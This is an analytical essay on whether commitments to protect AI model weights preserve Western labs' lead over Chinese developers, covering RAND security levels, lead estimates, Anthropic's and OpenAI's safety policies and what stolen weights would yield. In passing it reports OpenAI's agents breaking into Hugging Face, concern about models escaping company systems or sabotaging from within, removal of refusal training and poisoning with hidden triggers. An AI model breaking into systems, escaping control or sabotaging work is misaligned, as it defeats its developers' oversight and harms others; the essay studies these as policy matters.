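# Do Commitments to Protect Model Weights Strengthen Western AI Labs Against Chinese Rivals?

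## The argument and the terms it uses

Since 2023, the Western companies that build the most capable AI models have published voluntary safety policies. They promise to test their models for dangerous abilities and to strengthen protections to match as the models become more capable. Keeping these promises takes time, and critics object that Chinese developers have not made them, so a Western company that slows down for safety gives an advantage to rivals that do not.

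David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, argued that the United States is six to nine months ahead of China, so "every month counts", as quoted by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes on the risks of AI. Even people who want a slowdown accept part of this argument. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for democracies to pace AI development, but he warned that if they slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead, as quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article, calls the effect of a slowdown on the competitive balance unclear.

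Security looks like an exception among safety commitments because it may also hold back rivals. A company that spends three months testing a model for dangerous abilities finishes three months later, while its Chinese rival's progress is unaffected. Three months of security work causes the same delay, but if Chinese spies can steal the results of Western training runs, a company that does this work could end up further ahead than one that skips it.

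### What there is to steal

Model weights are the numbers that training produces, stored in a file that is terabytes in size for the largest models. A study of weight security by RAND (2024), an American research organisation, explains that this file is a good target because a rival that steals it doesn't need the chips, data and methods required to train an equal model from scratch. The rival needs only enough chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the structure into which the numbers fit), which it may be able to infer from the weights. It can then run and modify the model without any restriction or monitoring by the original developer.

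Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods and know-how that let a developer train better models on the same chips. They are harder to guard than model weights, which are stored in a huge file. RAND made this point about one such secret, the model's architecture, because an engineer can memorize it and many more employees need to know it than need to read the weights. This was one reason its study covered only weights.

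Compute is the computing power available for training and running models. Spies cannot copy it, though a Chinese company can buy or smuggle chips, or rent access to them.

The Western lead is the number of months by which the best Western model is ahead of the best Chinese one. It is different from one company's lead over its Western competitors. If Anthropic holds a model back for two months while OpenAI and Google carry on, Anthropic loses two months to them, but the Western lead shrinks only if Anthropic's model would have been the best in the West. The remaining lead is what is left of the Western lead after a successful theft of model weights.

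### Five levels of security

Most companies and policymakers use RAND's scale to describe how well model weights are protected. RAND researchers interviewed about thirty experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, listed 38 ways of stealing weights (including bribery, unknown software flaws and armed break-ins), and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each. The resulting scale has five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attack it should stop.

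| Level | Attacks the system should stop | Who carries them out |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers who attack at random |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attempts of moderate effort | Individual professionals; capable groups for whom the target has low priority |
| SL3 | Attacks by crime syndicates or insiders | Well-known criminal groups, rich terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
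| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies; the top cyber nations can run more than 100 such operations a year |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations that those states put first |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers. The wording for SL5 is more cautious, as a system at that level "could plausibly" be claimed to do so. In 2024 RAND judged that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

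The upper end of the scale matters most for an argument about Chinese espionage. SL3 should keep out a criminal gang, an industrial spy or an angry employee. SL4 is meant to stop the routine operations of a Chinese intelligence service, and SL5 a theft that Beijing ranks among its few highest priorities. A company can therefore keep a promise to reach SL3 and still be vulnerable to Chinese intelligence services.

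### How large the lead is

The most direct measurement comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that combines scores on many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. By this index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. This figure measures how long ago American models scored what the best Chinese model scores now, not how long a Chinese developer will take to match today's best American model.

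Epoch AI also estimates a shorter lag, four months, but this compares open-weight models (anyone may download their weights) with closed ones, whatever their country. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the researchers took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. Their test is lenient, because it counts an open model as having caught up if it comes out ahead in at least 5 percent of statistical resamplings of the scores. If the open model must have the higher score, the lag grows to six months. The strongest open models in the data, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, are Chinese, so the four-month figure is a fair proxy for China, though it ignores the models that Chinese companies keep closed. It is probably too low, because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and because leading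 American companies do not always release their best models.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), is narrower still and covers only hacking ability. The best open model at the time, the Chinese GLM-5.2 of June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated attacks on whole networks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. These results put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. AISI warned that the result can't be extended to other capabilities and doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two American models made in April 2026.

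Some evidence suggests that they have not done so yet. The British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, Moonshot's July 2026 model. It beat GLM-5.2 but fell far short of the leading American models at offensive cyber tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI cautioned that K3's cyber score rests on one benchmark with 41 tasks. On a wider set of nine benchmarks, including software engineering, science and mathematics, CAISI had placed another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, about eight months behind.

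80,000 Hours reports that the best Chinese models score about as well across dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier, although the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. Researchers would expect a lag of about 13 months based on compute alone. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, closes roughly half of the gap. Heffernan (2026), in *United States vs China*, attributes the 16-fold figure to the same institute and describes it as a ratio of training compute.

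Other published ratios measure different things. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* gives the United States five times China's compute and predicts that China will be three to six months behind. It draws on reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips in 2025 as American companies did. 80,000 Hours also mentions a factor of 50, but this compares what each country manufactures. Chinese companies make up much of that difference with American chips, many of them in rented data centres abroad.

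Other sources claim that the gap has nearly closed. Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports a difference of 2.7 percent from Stanford's AI Index, and Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) says K3 has nearly erased the American lead. Both rely on Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models and vote for the better one. Heffernan gives the ratings behind Stanford's percentage as 1,503 for the best American model in March 2026 and 1,464 for the best Chinese one. A percentage difference between such ratings means little because the scale has no natural zero. By the usual formula for ratings of this type, a 39-point difference means that voters would prefer the American model in about 56 of 100 comparisons. This small difference in voters' preferences is weak evidence about the models' ability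 to do difficult research or hacking, where the tests above still find a lag of months.

The lag may also be growing. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) put the gap at up to nine months in late November and pointed to export controls, China's still maturing chip industry and a crackdown on distillation. Four to nine months is a reasonable working range for the lag in late 2026.

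These figures cover only models that outsiders can test. A thief would target unreleased models, so the lag between public models may understate what a theft would bring. The same uncertainty exists on the Chinese side. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios in *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that Chinese developers may well have very good models that they keep private.

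### Where the argument comes from

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case at length in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought that American companies guarded their work about as well as ordinary start-ups do, and that Chinese intelligence would soon make that work a top target.

Aschenbrenner separated weights from secrets because they become valuable at different times. The weights of GPT-4, he wrote, were of little use to China without the recipe. The weights of a model that can do AI research by itself would be much more useful, because China could use copies of it to build better models, and even a country that had been far behind would then catch up. Secrets need protection years earlier, since companies are already working out the methods such a model will depend on. He considered leaked secrets the most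 likely way for China to stay competitive, and he judged them equivalent to a tenfold or larger increase in computing power.

He cared about the lead for the sake of safety as well as national power. He argued that a lead of one to two years would give the United States a reasonable margin to make superhuman AI safe, while a lead of one to two months would leave no margin, because both sides would be racing, cutting safety work and taking risks to get there first. He replied to the complaint that strict security slows research by saying that labs are better off keeping most of their speed than having everything stolen.

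The lead measured in 2026, seven months, falls between his two cases, and he did not discuss what a lead of that length would make possible. Perfect security would at best keep theft from shortening it, and would not by itself extend it to the one to two years he wanted. He also expected American companies to be years ahead by default if they kept their secrets, but they are not years ahead. Leaks, distillation or Chinese skill could explain this, and a lag on benchmarks is consistent with all three.

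Others have since made similar arguments. The closest is Covino and Delaney's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, which argues that the American advantage depends on protecting breakthroughs from theft and sabotage, that unreleased models are the most valuable target, and that companies cannot protect them without the government. Anthropic's essay on AI leadership in 2028 holds that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, though by closing gaps in export controls and stopping distillation. Amodei's essay on pacing links the lead to safety. He wants it to be as large as possible so that democracies have room to slow down. Anthropic and Amodei thus share Aschenbrenner's view of what a lead is good for, but how much of that lead depends on preventing theft is a separate question.

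### The four premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. If Chinese spies stole the weights or the algorithmic secrets of a leading Western company, a Chinese developer could close much of the gap.
2. Security commitments by Western companies make such a theft much less likely.
3. The delay that these commitments cause takes fewer months off the Western lead than the commitments save.
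4. A wider Western lead lowers the danger from advanced AI.
5. Therefore Western companies have good reason to make security commitments even while Chinese developers make none.

Premise 1 is false if something other than weights and secrets holds Chinese developers back, most obviously a shortage of compute. A developer with a fraction of the chips can run fewer copies of a stolen model and try fewer experiments with it, and the model becomes outdated as its original owner trains the next one. The premise also fails if Chinese developers can get the same knowledge without stealing it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists gossip among researchers, job changes, and reconstruction from public information as ordinary ways to do so. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release,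 although little about it was public. Where methods spread that fast, theft only gives Chinese developers the knowledge sooner.

Premise 2 fails if the promised protection is too weak to stop the attacker, as SL3 is against a determined state. It would also fail if protection were uneven across companies, because a thief needs only one copy of one model near the frontier. If one company guards such a model poorly, the others' efforts may only change which company the thief targets.

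Premise 3 comes down to arithmetic. Let L be the Western lead in months and R the remaining lead after a theft. Let p be the probability of a theft without the commitment, q the probability with it, and d the months of lead that the delay costs. Counting the delay in full whether or not a theft occurs, the commitment raises the expected lead when

(p − q) × (L − R) > d.

Suppose the lead is seven months, a theft would cut it to one, and the commitment lowers the risk of theft from 50 to 20 percent. Only the seven months come from the measurements above; the other numbers are invented for illustration. The commitment then saves 0.3 × 6, or 1.8 months, and any delay longer than that makes the Western lead shorter on average. With an 18-month lead, the saving would be 5.1 months. Security is therefore worth more when the lead is long, and the small lead that makes critics worry about delay also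 limits how much a theft could take away. The lead lost to delay, d, depends heavily on what a company has promised. Building protections alongside normal work may barely shorten the lead, while holding a model back until they are ready can shorten it considerably.

The first three premises, if true, show that security keeps Western companies ahead. Concluding that this reduces danger requires premise 4, which is false if the leading companies use their lead to go even faster. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. In practice the answer seemed to be that more is always better, in which case no lead would ever be large enough to justify slowing down. Premise 4 could also fail because of how China responds. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticizes Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive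 steps look like aggression to another and set off an arms race. Protecting one's own weights is about as defensive as a step can be, so the criticism applies more strongly to export controls than to security. It still applies to security if Beijing concludes that the purpose is to keep China permanently behind.

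## When a security promise is a restraint

A security promise shortens the lead mainly when it restrains a company, meaning that the company gives up something it would otherwise do with its models, such as training, running or releasing one. Spending alone doesn't count as restraint, because every security measure uses money that could have paid for research, and a term that covered every promise would be useless.

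In an investment commitment, a company promises to build stated security protections while training and release go ahead as planned. In a gating commitment, it promises not to train or release a model until stated protections are in place. A company can make either promise conditional on its rivals doing the same, or reserve the right to stop if they don't. A recommendation describes what the whole industry ought to do and binds nobody, including the company that wrote it.

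### Four cases

A company that hires a hundred security engineers and delays nothing has invested in security without restraining its development. That investment can still be large. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic expected a single security standard to require roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees. Some of those people could have done research instead, but the next model still starts training on schedule.

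A company that promises not to train its next model until its security reaches SL4 has made a gating commitment. The promise restrains the company only if the researchers are ready to train before the security team has finished. Training then has to wait, and nobody can say in advance for how long. If the security team finishes first, the company gives up nothing, and the promise has served only as a deadline.

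A third company finishes a model and withholds it from the public. This is clearly a restraint, since the company gives up revenue, but it does little for security. Customers who use a model over the internet never receive its weights, which stay on the company's servers whether or not the model is released, and spies can still reach them there. Withholding the model does make distillation harder, because outsiders get no outputs to train on.

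The last company publishes its weights. It has shown no restraint, and it has nothing left to guard for that model because anyone in China can download it. A promise not to publish can be a restraint for a company that has built its business on open-weight models, since it would have to give up its usual way of releasing them, but a company that sells access to closed models and never meant to publish them gives up nothing.

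### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's policy best shows how these promises work, because the company has rewritten it several times and published each version. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023 and that 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones.

In the early versions, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risk acceptable. It grouped these measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a scale of its own that is separate from RAND's. In version 2.2, ASL-3 security was meant to stop thieves who don't work for a state. Anthropic required it for models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and for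 models that could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. ASL-4 security would protect against theft by states. Anthropic required at least this level once a model could dramatically speed up AI progress, but had not yet defined what ASL-4 would involve.

Anthropic also described what it would do if a model needed ASL-3 security and didn't have it. It could first use a faster substitute that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If no substitute worked, it would delete the weights. In the meantime, it would monitor any new model in training and pause if that model became as capable as the one it could not yet protect. Anthropic considered ASL-3 security sufficient to continue training, even if its safeguards against misuse by customers were unfinished. It expected to need the harsher steps only rarely, because substitutes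 would usually be available.

This promise had an exception for competitors from the start. As Williams and Freund recount, the 2023 version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, for example if a clearly bad actor was moving so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent. From the second version onwards, the condition was easier to meet. Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own models would then add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge how high that total was and press the US government to regulate. A Chinese developer with no safety commitments could have triggered this exception just by catching up.

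### The spies that ASL-3 leaves out

Version 2.2, which took effect on 14 May 2025, narrowed the security standard shortly before Anthropic had to meet it. The company applied ASL-3 protections for the first time later that month.

ASL-3 covered criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that attack many targets at once with standard techniques. It already excluded state programmes that single out Anthropic, along with about ten non-state groups with comparable resources. The only insiders it had excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In May, Anthropic extended the exclusion to every insider who has standing access to the systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access. The standard still covered employees without such access, who are the least able to steal the weights.

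Anthropic gave its reasons in the list of changes. The weapons risk behind ASL-3 comes from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which they are more likely to do through a jailbreak (a trick that makes a model ignore its restrictions) than through theft. The few employees who could steal the weights add little to that risk. The danger from models that do research is that they might sabotage the company from within, which generally requires no theft.

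These reasons make sense for the harms Anthropic was trying to prevent. They do not apply to a government that wants the weights to catch up, since it needs only one copy and could get it by recruiting one employee. ASL-3 may therefore be a reasonable standard against amateur weapon makers and still do little to protect the Western lead. Under version 2.2, the promise that mattered for the lead was ASL-4.

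### SL4 becomes a recommendation

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy still commits Anthropic to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, but moves protection against states into the industry recommendations.

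Anthropic recommended that once AI systems can automate the work of large research teams, developers should make a strong case that stolen weights won't make a catastrophe significantly more likely, even if a leading state backs the thief. It thought this would probably require security roughly at SL4, and it recommended a similar standard for models that help to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. But it wrote that it could not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

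Its own plan for models that automate research commits it to investments instead. The company promised to fund and complete research projects on unconventional ways to stop the world's best-resourced attackers. It also promised to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by insiders. Anthropic (2026) reported in April that it had launched the projects and set more detailed goals for them. These projects may one day produce better protection than SL4, but the company does not have to delay any training run for them.

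Even the ASL-3 promise now restrains Anthropic less. The company met that standard in 2025, so maintaining it delays nothing. Williams and Freund consider it unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it fell below the standard, because the new version no longer contains the general promise to pause.

### When Anthropic would still wait

The current wording is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July. An appendix on competitors lists the situations in which Anthropic promises to respond to other developers' actions. Two of them, both concerning "highly capable" models, can lead to a delay. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automated research.

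If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. In the appendix, Anthropic also commits to making a significant effort to match a competitor's protection if it is much better and Anthropic could copy it at similar cost, but it won't necessarily delay anything. The company says it would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

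If Anthropic and OpenAI both had highly capable, well-protected models, and a Chinese developer with poor protections would soon have one, Anthropic would have no obligation to wait, because it wouldn't be alone in the lead and its competitors wouldn't all have strong measures. If the Chinese developer were years behind, it would presumably not count as a competitor that will "soon" have such a model, and Anthropic's promise would depend on Western companies alone. A long Western lead therefore makes Anthropic's remaining promise to wait more likely to apply. Theft of a highly capable model would make it less likely to apply, because a developer with weaker protections would then have such a model.

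In another clause, which first appeared in version 3.0, Anthropic recommends that developers protect their model weights against the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats.

The clause rests on a different view of why theft is bad. If a Chinese developer accepted the same safety rules as everyone else and then stole an American model, the Western lead would shrink as much as after any other theft. Anthropic's wording implies that this theft would matter much less, because the thief would run the model under the same rules. As long as Chinese developers stay outside any such regime, Western companies should defend against them on either view. The two views would conflict if China joined. Even then, a regime that bound only companies might not remove the threat, because a Chinese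 developer that follows safety rules has no control over what its government steals. Under the clause as written, a Western competitor outside such a regime could also count as a threat.

### Karnofsky's reasons and GovAI's assessment

Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, favored dropping the gate mainly because he thought Anthropic could not meet it in time. The company's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the ASL-4 thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready for state attackers by then without pausing development, possibly for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should do either alone. He argued that some companies close behind the frontier would treat a pause as an opportunity, and that Anthropic would look alarmist.

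He also thought that the old policy gave Anthropic's staff a reason to find that a model had not crossed a threshold, because admitting that it had could force the company to stop. Williams and Freund report this concern as well, and it applies to any gate that a company operates on its own. A promise to wait for SL4 once a model becomes dangerous works only if the company is willing to call the model dangerous.

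Karnofsky also had doubts about the ASL-3 standard's effect on security itself. The standard had pushed Anthropic to expand its security staff, which he considered good. But it had also concentrated their work on protecting weights, especially by limiting how fast data can leave the company's systems, so that a thief can't quickly copy a huge file. He was less sure this focus was worthwhile, because the same effort might have protected against a wider range of threats. If he is right, a strict promise about weights could leave algorithmic secrets less well protected than a looser promise about security in general.

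Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but became more positive after studying it. They write that Anthropic has weakened its future security commitments. The company used to begin with strong protections that it could lower if competitors didn't match them. It now begins with weaker ones, which it will strengthen if others do so or if it has a clear lead. Williams and Freund worry that dropping the promise to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But they had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think being honest about this is better than keeping a promise the company would break.

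If their doubt was justified, the old ASL-4 promise never offered much protection, and little security was lost in February 2026. Anthropic did lose a source of pressure, since breaking a public promise to pause would have embarrassed it. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could have made more promises that didn't depend on anyone else, such as a minimum level of staffing or investment for its safety goals. For security, this would be an investment commitment that outsiders could check.

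### Falling behind whom?

This history is awkward for the argument that labs can commit to security without fear of falling behind because it also holds back rivals. Anthropic made its most demanding security promise conditional because of that fear. It explained that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. In that explanation, Anthropic grouped all safety measures together and didn't consider that strong security might slow the others down by denying them stolen models, although it has argued elsewhere that democracies should extend their lead over China.

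One reply is that the competitors in question include Western ones. Nothing in the appendix limits the word to Chinese developers, and Anthropic's closest rivals are American. Suppose that Anthropic and OpenAI are both seven months ahead of the best Chinese developer, and Anthropic alone pauses for six months to reach SL4. The Western lead is still seven months because OpenAI has carried on, but Anthropic is now six months behind OpenAI and one month ahead of the best Chinese developer. So a security gate could leave the Western lead unchanged and still be ruinous for the company that adopts it. Anthropic's retreat shows that one company can stand to lose too much ground this way, but it doesn't show whether the West as a whole would lose.

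The reply helps the argument less than it appears to, because Chinese spies who can't get into Anthropic can try OpenAI, whose model is now better. To protect the lead, all the leading Western companies would have to reach SL4, and if they all stopped training until they did, the whole delay would come off their lead. Even if theft were otherwise certain and SL4 made it impossible, the pause could save only the months of lead that a theft would have taken. If a theft would cut a seven-month lead to one month, a pause longer than six months would lose more time than it saved. If the pause took years, as Karnofsky feared, the companies would lose far more time than they could save.

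Joint investment avoids this limit because nobody stops training. It also creates less of a problem between Western rivals, since a company that outspends its competitors on security gives up money but little or no time. The promises that Anthropic kept without conditions in 2026 are of this kind.

### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI's current documents also mix investment with gates. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to explain how the company meets its legal obligations, describes protecting unreleased model weights with encryption, continuous monitoring, and access controls that include detailed logs and approval by more than one person. The framework lists measures, whereas Anthropic defined ASL-3 by the attackers it should stop. Outsiders can check whether a company uses encryption, but they learn little from that about whether a Chinese intelligence service could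 get in.

In OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework*, which is still in use, the company promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines High as the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical as the ability to open up new ones.

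In August 2026, this kind of gate delayed training at OpenAI. The company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that its upcoming Astra model might have Critical hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When OpenAI announced this on 18 August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of other jobs were waiting until they met new security requirements. OpenAI wrote that the work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

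OpenAI accepted this delay while its competitors carried on, so the fear of falling behind doesn't always stop a lab from slowing down. But the new requirements were meant to keep models from getting out of the company's systems, not to protect a lead by keeping thieves out. OpenAI isolated risky jobs from the internet and its other networks, and reduced the number of accounts with permanent access rights, which should hinder spies as well as misbehaving models. Other measures, such as monitoring what models do during training, would do little against an employee who copies a file.

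## What stolen weights would give a Chinese developer

An employee who copied the weights of a leading American model for a Chinese developer would hand over the product of work that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to an estimate in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes that developers should need government approval for their most capable models, calls access to the weights "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself", which implies that a theft would close the whole gap between the two developers' models. RAND made a weaker claim, quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), that stolen weights would sometimes let a thief use the whole model very cheaply.

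The claim of equivalence is nearly right for one model on the day of the theft. But the company that trained the model also knows how it did so, owns or rents the chips it used, and is usually already working on the next model.

### Using the file

A Chinese developer would first have to get the stolen model running, which should not be hard for a leading company. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. So Moonshot's engineers already know how to run a very large model.

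The thief would also escape most of the safeguards. An American company can filter customers' requests, watch for misuse and ban accounts, but these controls run on its own servers and would not come with the weights. The weights would still include the model's training to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief could remove it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains that people who download open-weight models can already remove such restrictions. Bengio and colleagues add that a thief would not face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage legitimate developers to be careful.

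The joint British and American test of K3 gives an idea of how much hacking ability a thief would gain. The testers ran the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, roughly as a thief would. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in 41 tasks that required turning a known flaw in browser software into a working attack, the most capable closed models gained full control over what the program ran in 20 cases on average, while K3 never did. In a simulated 32-step break-in to a company network, the leading American models got to step 28.5 on average and K3 to step 17. The strongest American models finished all the steps six or seven times out of ten, and K3 once. With stolen weights, a Chinese hacking unit could make up this difference without doing any AI research.

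A developer would probably be more interested in training the model further. Bengio and colleagues note that improvements in AI increasingly come from techniques developers use after a model's initial training. A Chinese company with good techniques of its own could apply them to a stronger model than it could have trained itself. It could also use the stolen model to generate training data for its own models, without the account bans that hinder distillation.

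Finally, the developer could use the model to write code and run experiments for AI research. The gain depends on how much better the stolen model is than the one its researchers already use. If theirs is about seven months behind, the stolen model would be a better assistant, but they already have a fairly good one.

### What the file leaves out

A thief can't tell from the weights which data the developers used and in what order, how they rewarded the model during training, or which of their experiments failed. Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, described the same problem with other technologies in his April 2026 testimony to a congressional commission, *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (Lohn, 2026). His example was the machines that print the most advanced chips. They are hard to build even from stolen designs, and keeping them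 running takes experience that teams of engineers have gathered over decades. He warned that companies are now writing down more of this kind of knowledge for their AI systems to use, which also makes it easier to steal.

Stealing one model also doesn't give the thief the next one. Suppose Chinese developers would otherwise stay seven months behind, and spies copy the best American model on the day its training ends, cutting the gap to zero. Seven months later, the Chinese developer would have built an equally good model anyway, and the American company would be seven months ahead again. The lead averages 3.5 months while it grows back. The formula for premise 3 uses a single number for the remaining lead R, but after a real theft R would start near zero and rise.

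This recovery would be slower if the stolen model sped up the thief's own research, or if the thief could keep improving it at the usual pace. It wouldn't happen if the spies kept their access and copied each new model as it appeared. So lasting access to a company's systems is worth much more than a copy of one model.

Finally, a developer would need chips to run the stolen model. A shortage could limit a large developer's use of the model but wouldn't prevent it. If K3's weights are compressed to half a byte per parameter, as is common, they take up 1.4 terabytes. Holding them requires the memory of 18 Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip, plus extra memory for the model to use while it answers. American companies don't publish the size of their closed models, but even one several times larger than K3 would fit on a small fraction of a big Chinese company's chips.

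The shortage limits how many copies the thief can run and how long each can work. If the estimate of a 16-fold American advantage in computing power is right, Chinese companies together could run about one copy for every 16 in the United States. Each copy might also do worse on hard problems. Bengio and colleagues write that developers now improve results by letting a model use more computing power on intermediate steps before it answers. A developer that has to ration chips can run fewer of these steps, so it gets worse results from the same weights.

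Part of this limit is Beijing's own choice. Lohn testified that smugglers had brought billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips into China. Yet Lohn also testified that, according to the US commerce secretary, China had bought none of the chips Washington had recently cleared for export. The Chinese government apparently preferred to build its own chip industry, even if that meant shortages. It might reconsider if a stolen model were good enough to justify more chips. China is also much better placed than any other US rival to use stolen weights on a large scale, because China and the United States together control about 90 percent of the computing power behind frontier AI, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

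A cautious thief would also worry about whether the model is safe to use. Lohn pointed to research showing that 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in a model, and to leaked Anthropic code with a routine for poisoning models that try to copy its product. He thinks the Chinese government, which already worries about the worldviews built into foreign AI, will have noticed both. Testing a stolen model for such tampering takes time, and the model loses value every month.

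### If the model could do AI research

All this assumes a model that helps researchers but doesn't replace them. Lohn described the American companies' goal as a system that can do the work of much of the labor force and improve itself, giving whoever has it runaway advantages. A thief with the weights of such a system could use it to work out the missing training methods and design its own successor. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that weights become the main thing worth stealing once such a system exists.

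A Chinese developer that stole the weights would still be short of chips, and it's unclear how much that would matter. If progress in AI comes mostly from good ideas, a modest number of copies of the model, doing research around the clock, might be enough to keep up. If it comes mostly from large experiments, the American owner could run many more of them and would pull ahead again, perhaps faster than it could today. Nobody has yet observed a model that can do research this way, so the evidence can't settle the question.

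The value of a theft rises in either case. Even if a Chinese developer later fell behind, it would have advanced faster with the stolen model than with its human researchers alone. And if AI progress speeds up, a seven-month lead will mean a much larger difference in ability than it does now. The first premise is therefore weaker for 2026 models than for the ones the companies hope to build. A company that waits for such a model to improve its security will probably be too late, because some protections take years to put in place.

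### China's reasons to steal

Lohn told the commission that China had limited reasons to steal AI until recently, but that this was changing because the leading models had started to give an advantage in hacking. In 2025, a system from the company XBow topped a ranking of people and programs that find software flaws for rewards. Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed security experts even more. Anthropic had not released it to the public, so Lohn said China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. The companies also hold lists of thousands of newly found flaws, which spies would want even if they couldn't get the weights.

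A company that withholds a model because it is dangerous makes the model more attractive to thieves. Government restrictions can have the same effect. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, and that Anthropic disabled them for everyone. Each restriction on release leaves foreign governments with fewer legal ways to study the best American models, which is a reason to combine such restrictions with stronger security.

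Lohn also thinks Americans wrongly assume that China wants exactly what they want. American companies compete to build the most capable system at almost any cost, while Chinese companies compete for wide adoption by giving away cheaper models that are good enough for many purposes. A stolen model that is expensive to run doesn't suit that strategy very well, and a company that published it would risk exposing the theft.

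Chinese intelligence services thus seem to have a stronger motive for theft than companies like Moonshot or DeepSeek. A service that kept a stolen model for its own hacking would do harm, but it wouldn't bring any Chinese developer closer to the frontier, which is what the first premise concerns. It might also share the model with developers, though. Lohn expects theft to help Chinese industry as well as hurt American companies. Talks between Presidents Obama and Xi raised hopes that China would stop hacking for commercial gain, but he sees little sign that China still feels bound to do so.

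### The public record of theft

As of December 2025, no theft of model weights had been confirmed and publicly documented, according to Bengio and colleagues. They mention other break-ins at leading AI companies, including one into Microsoft's email systems. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer in the best-known Chinese case, took documents about AI computing systems, not weights.

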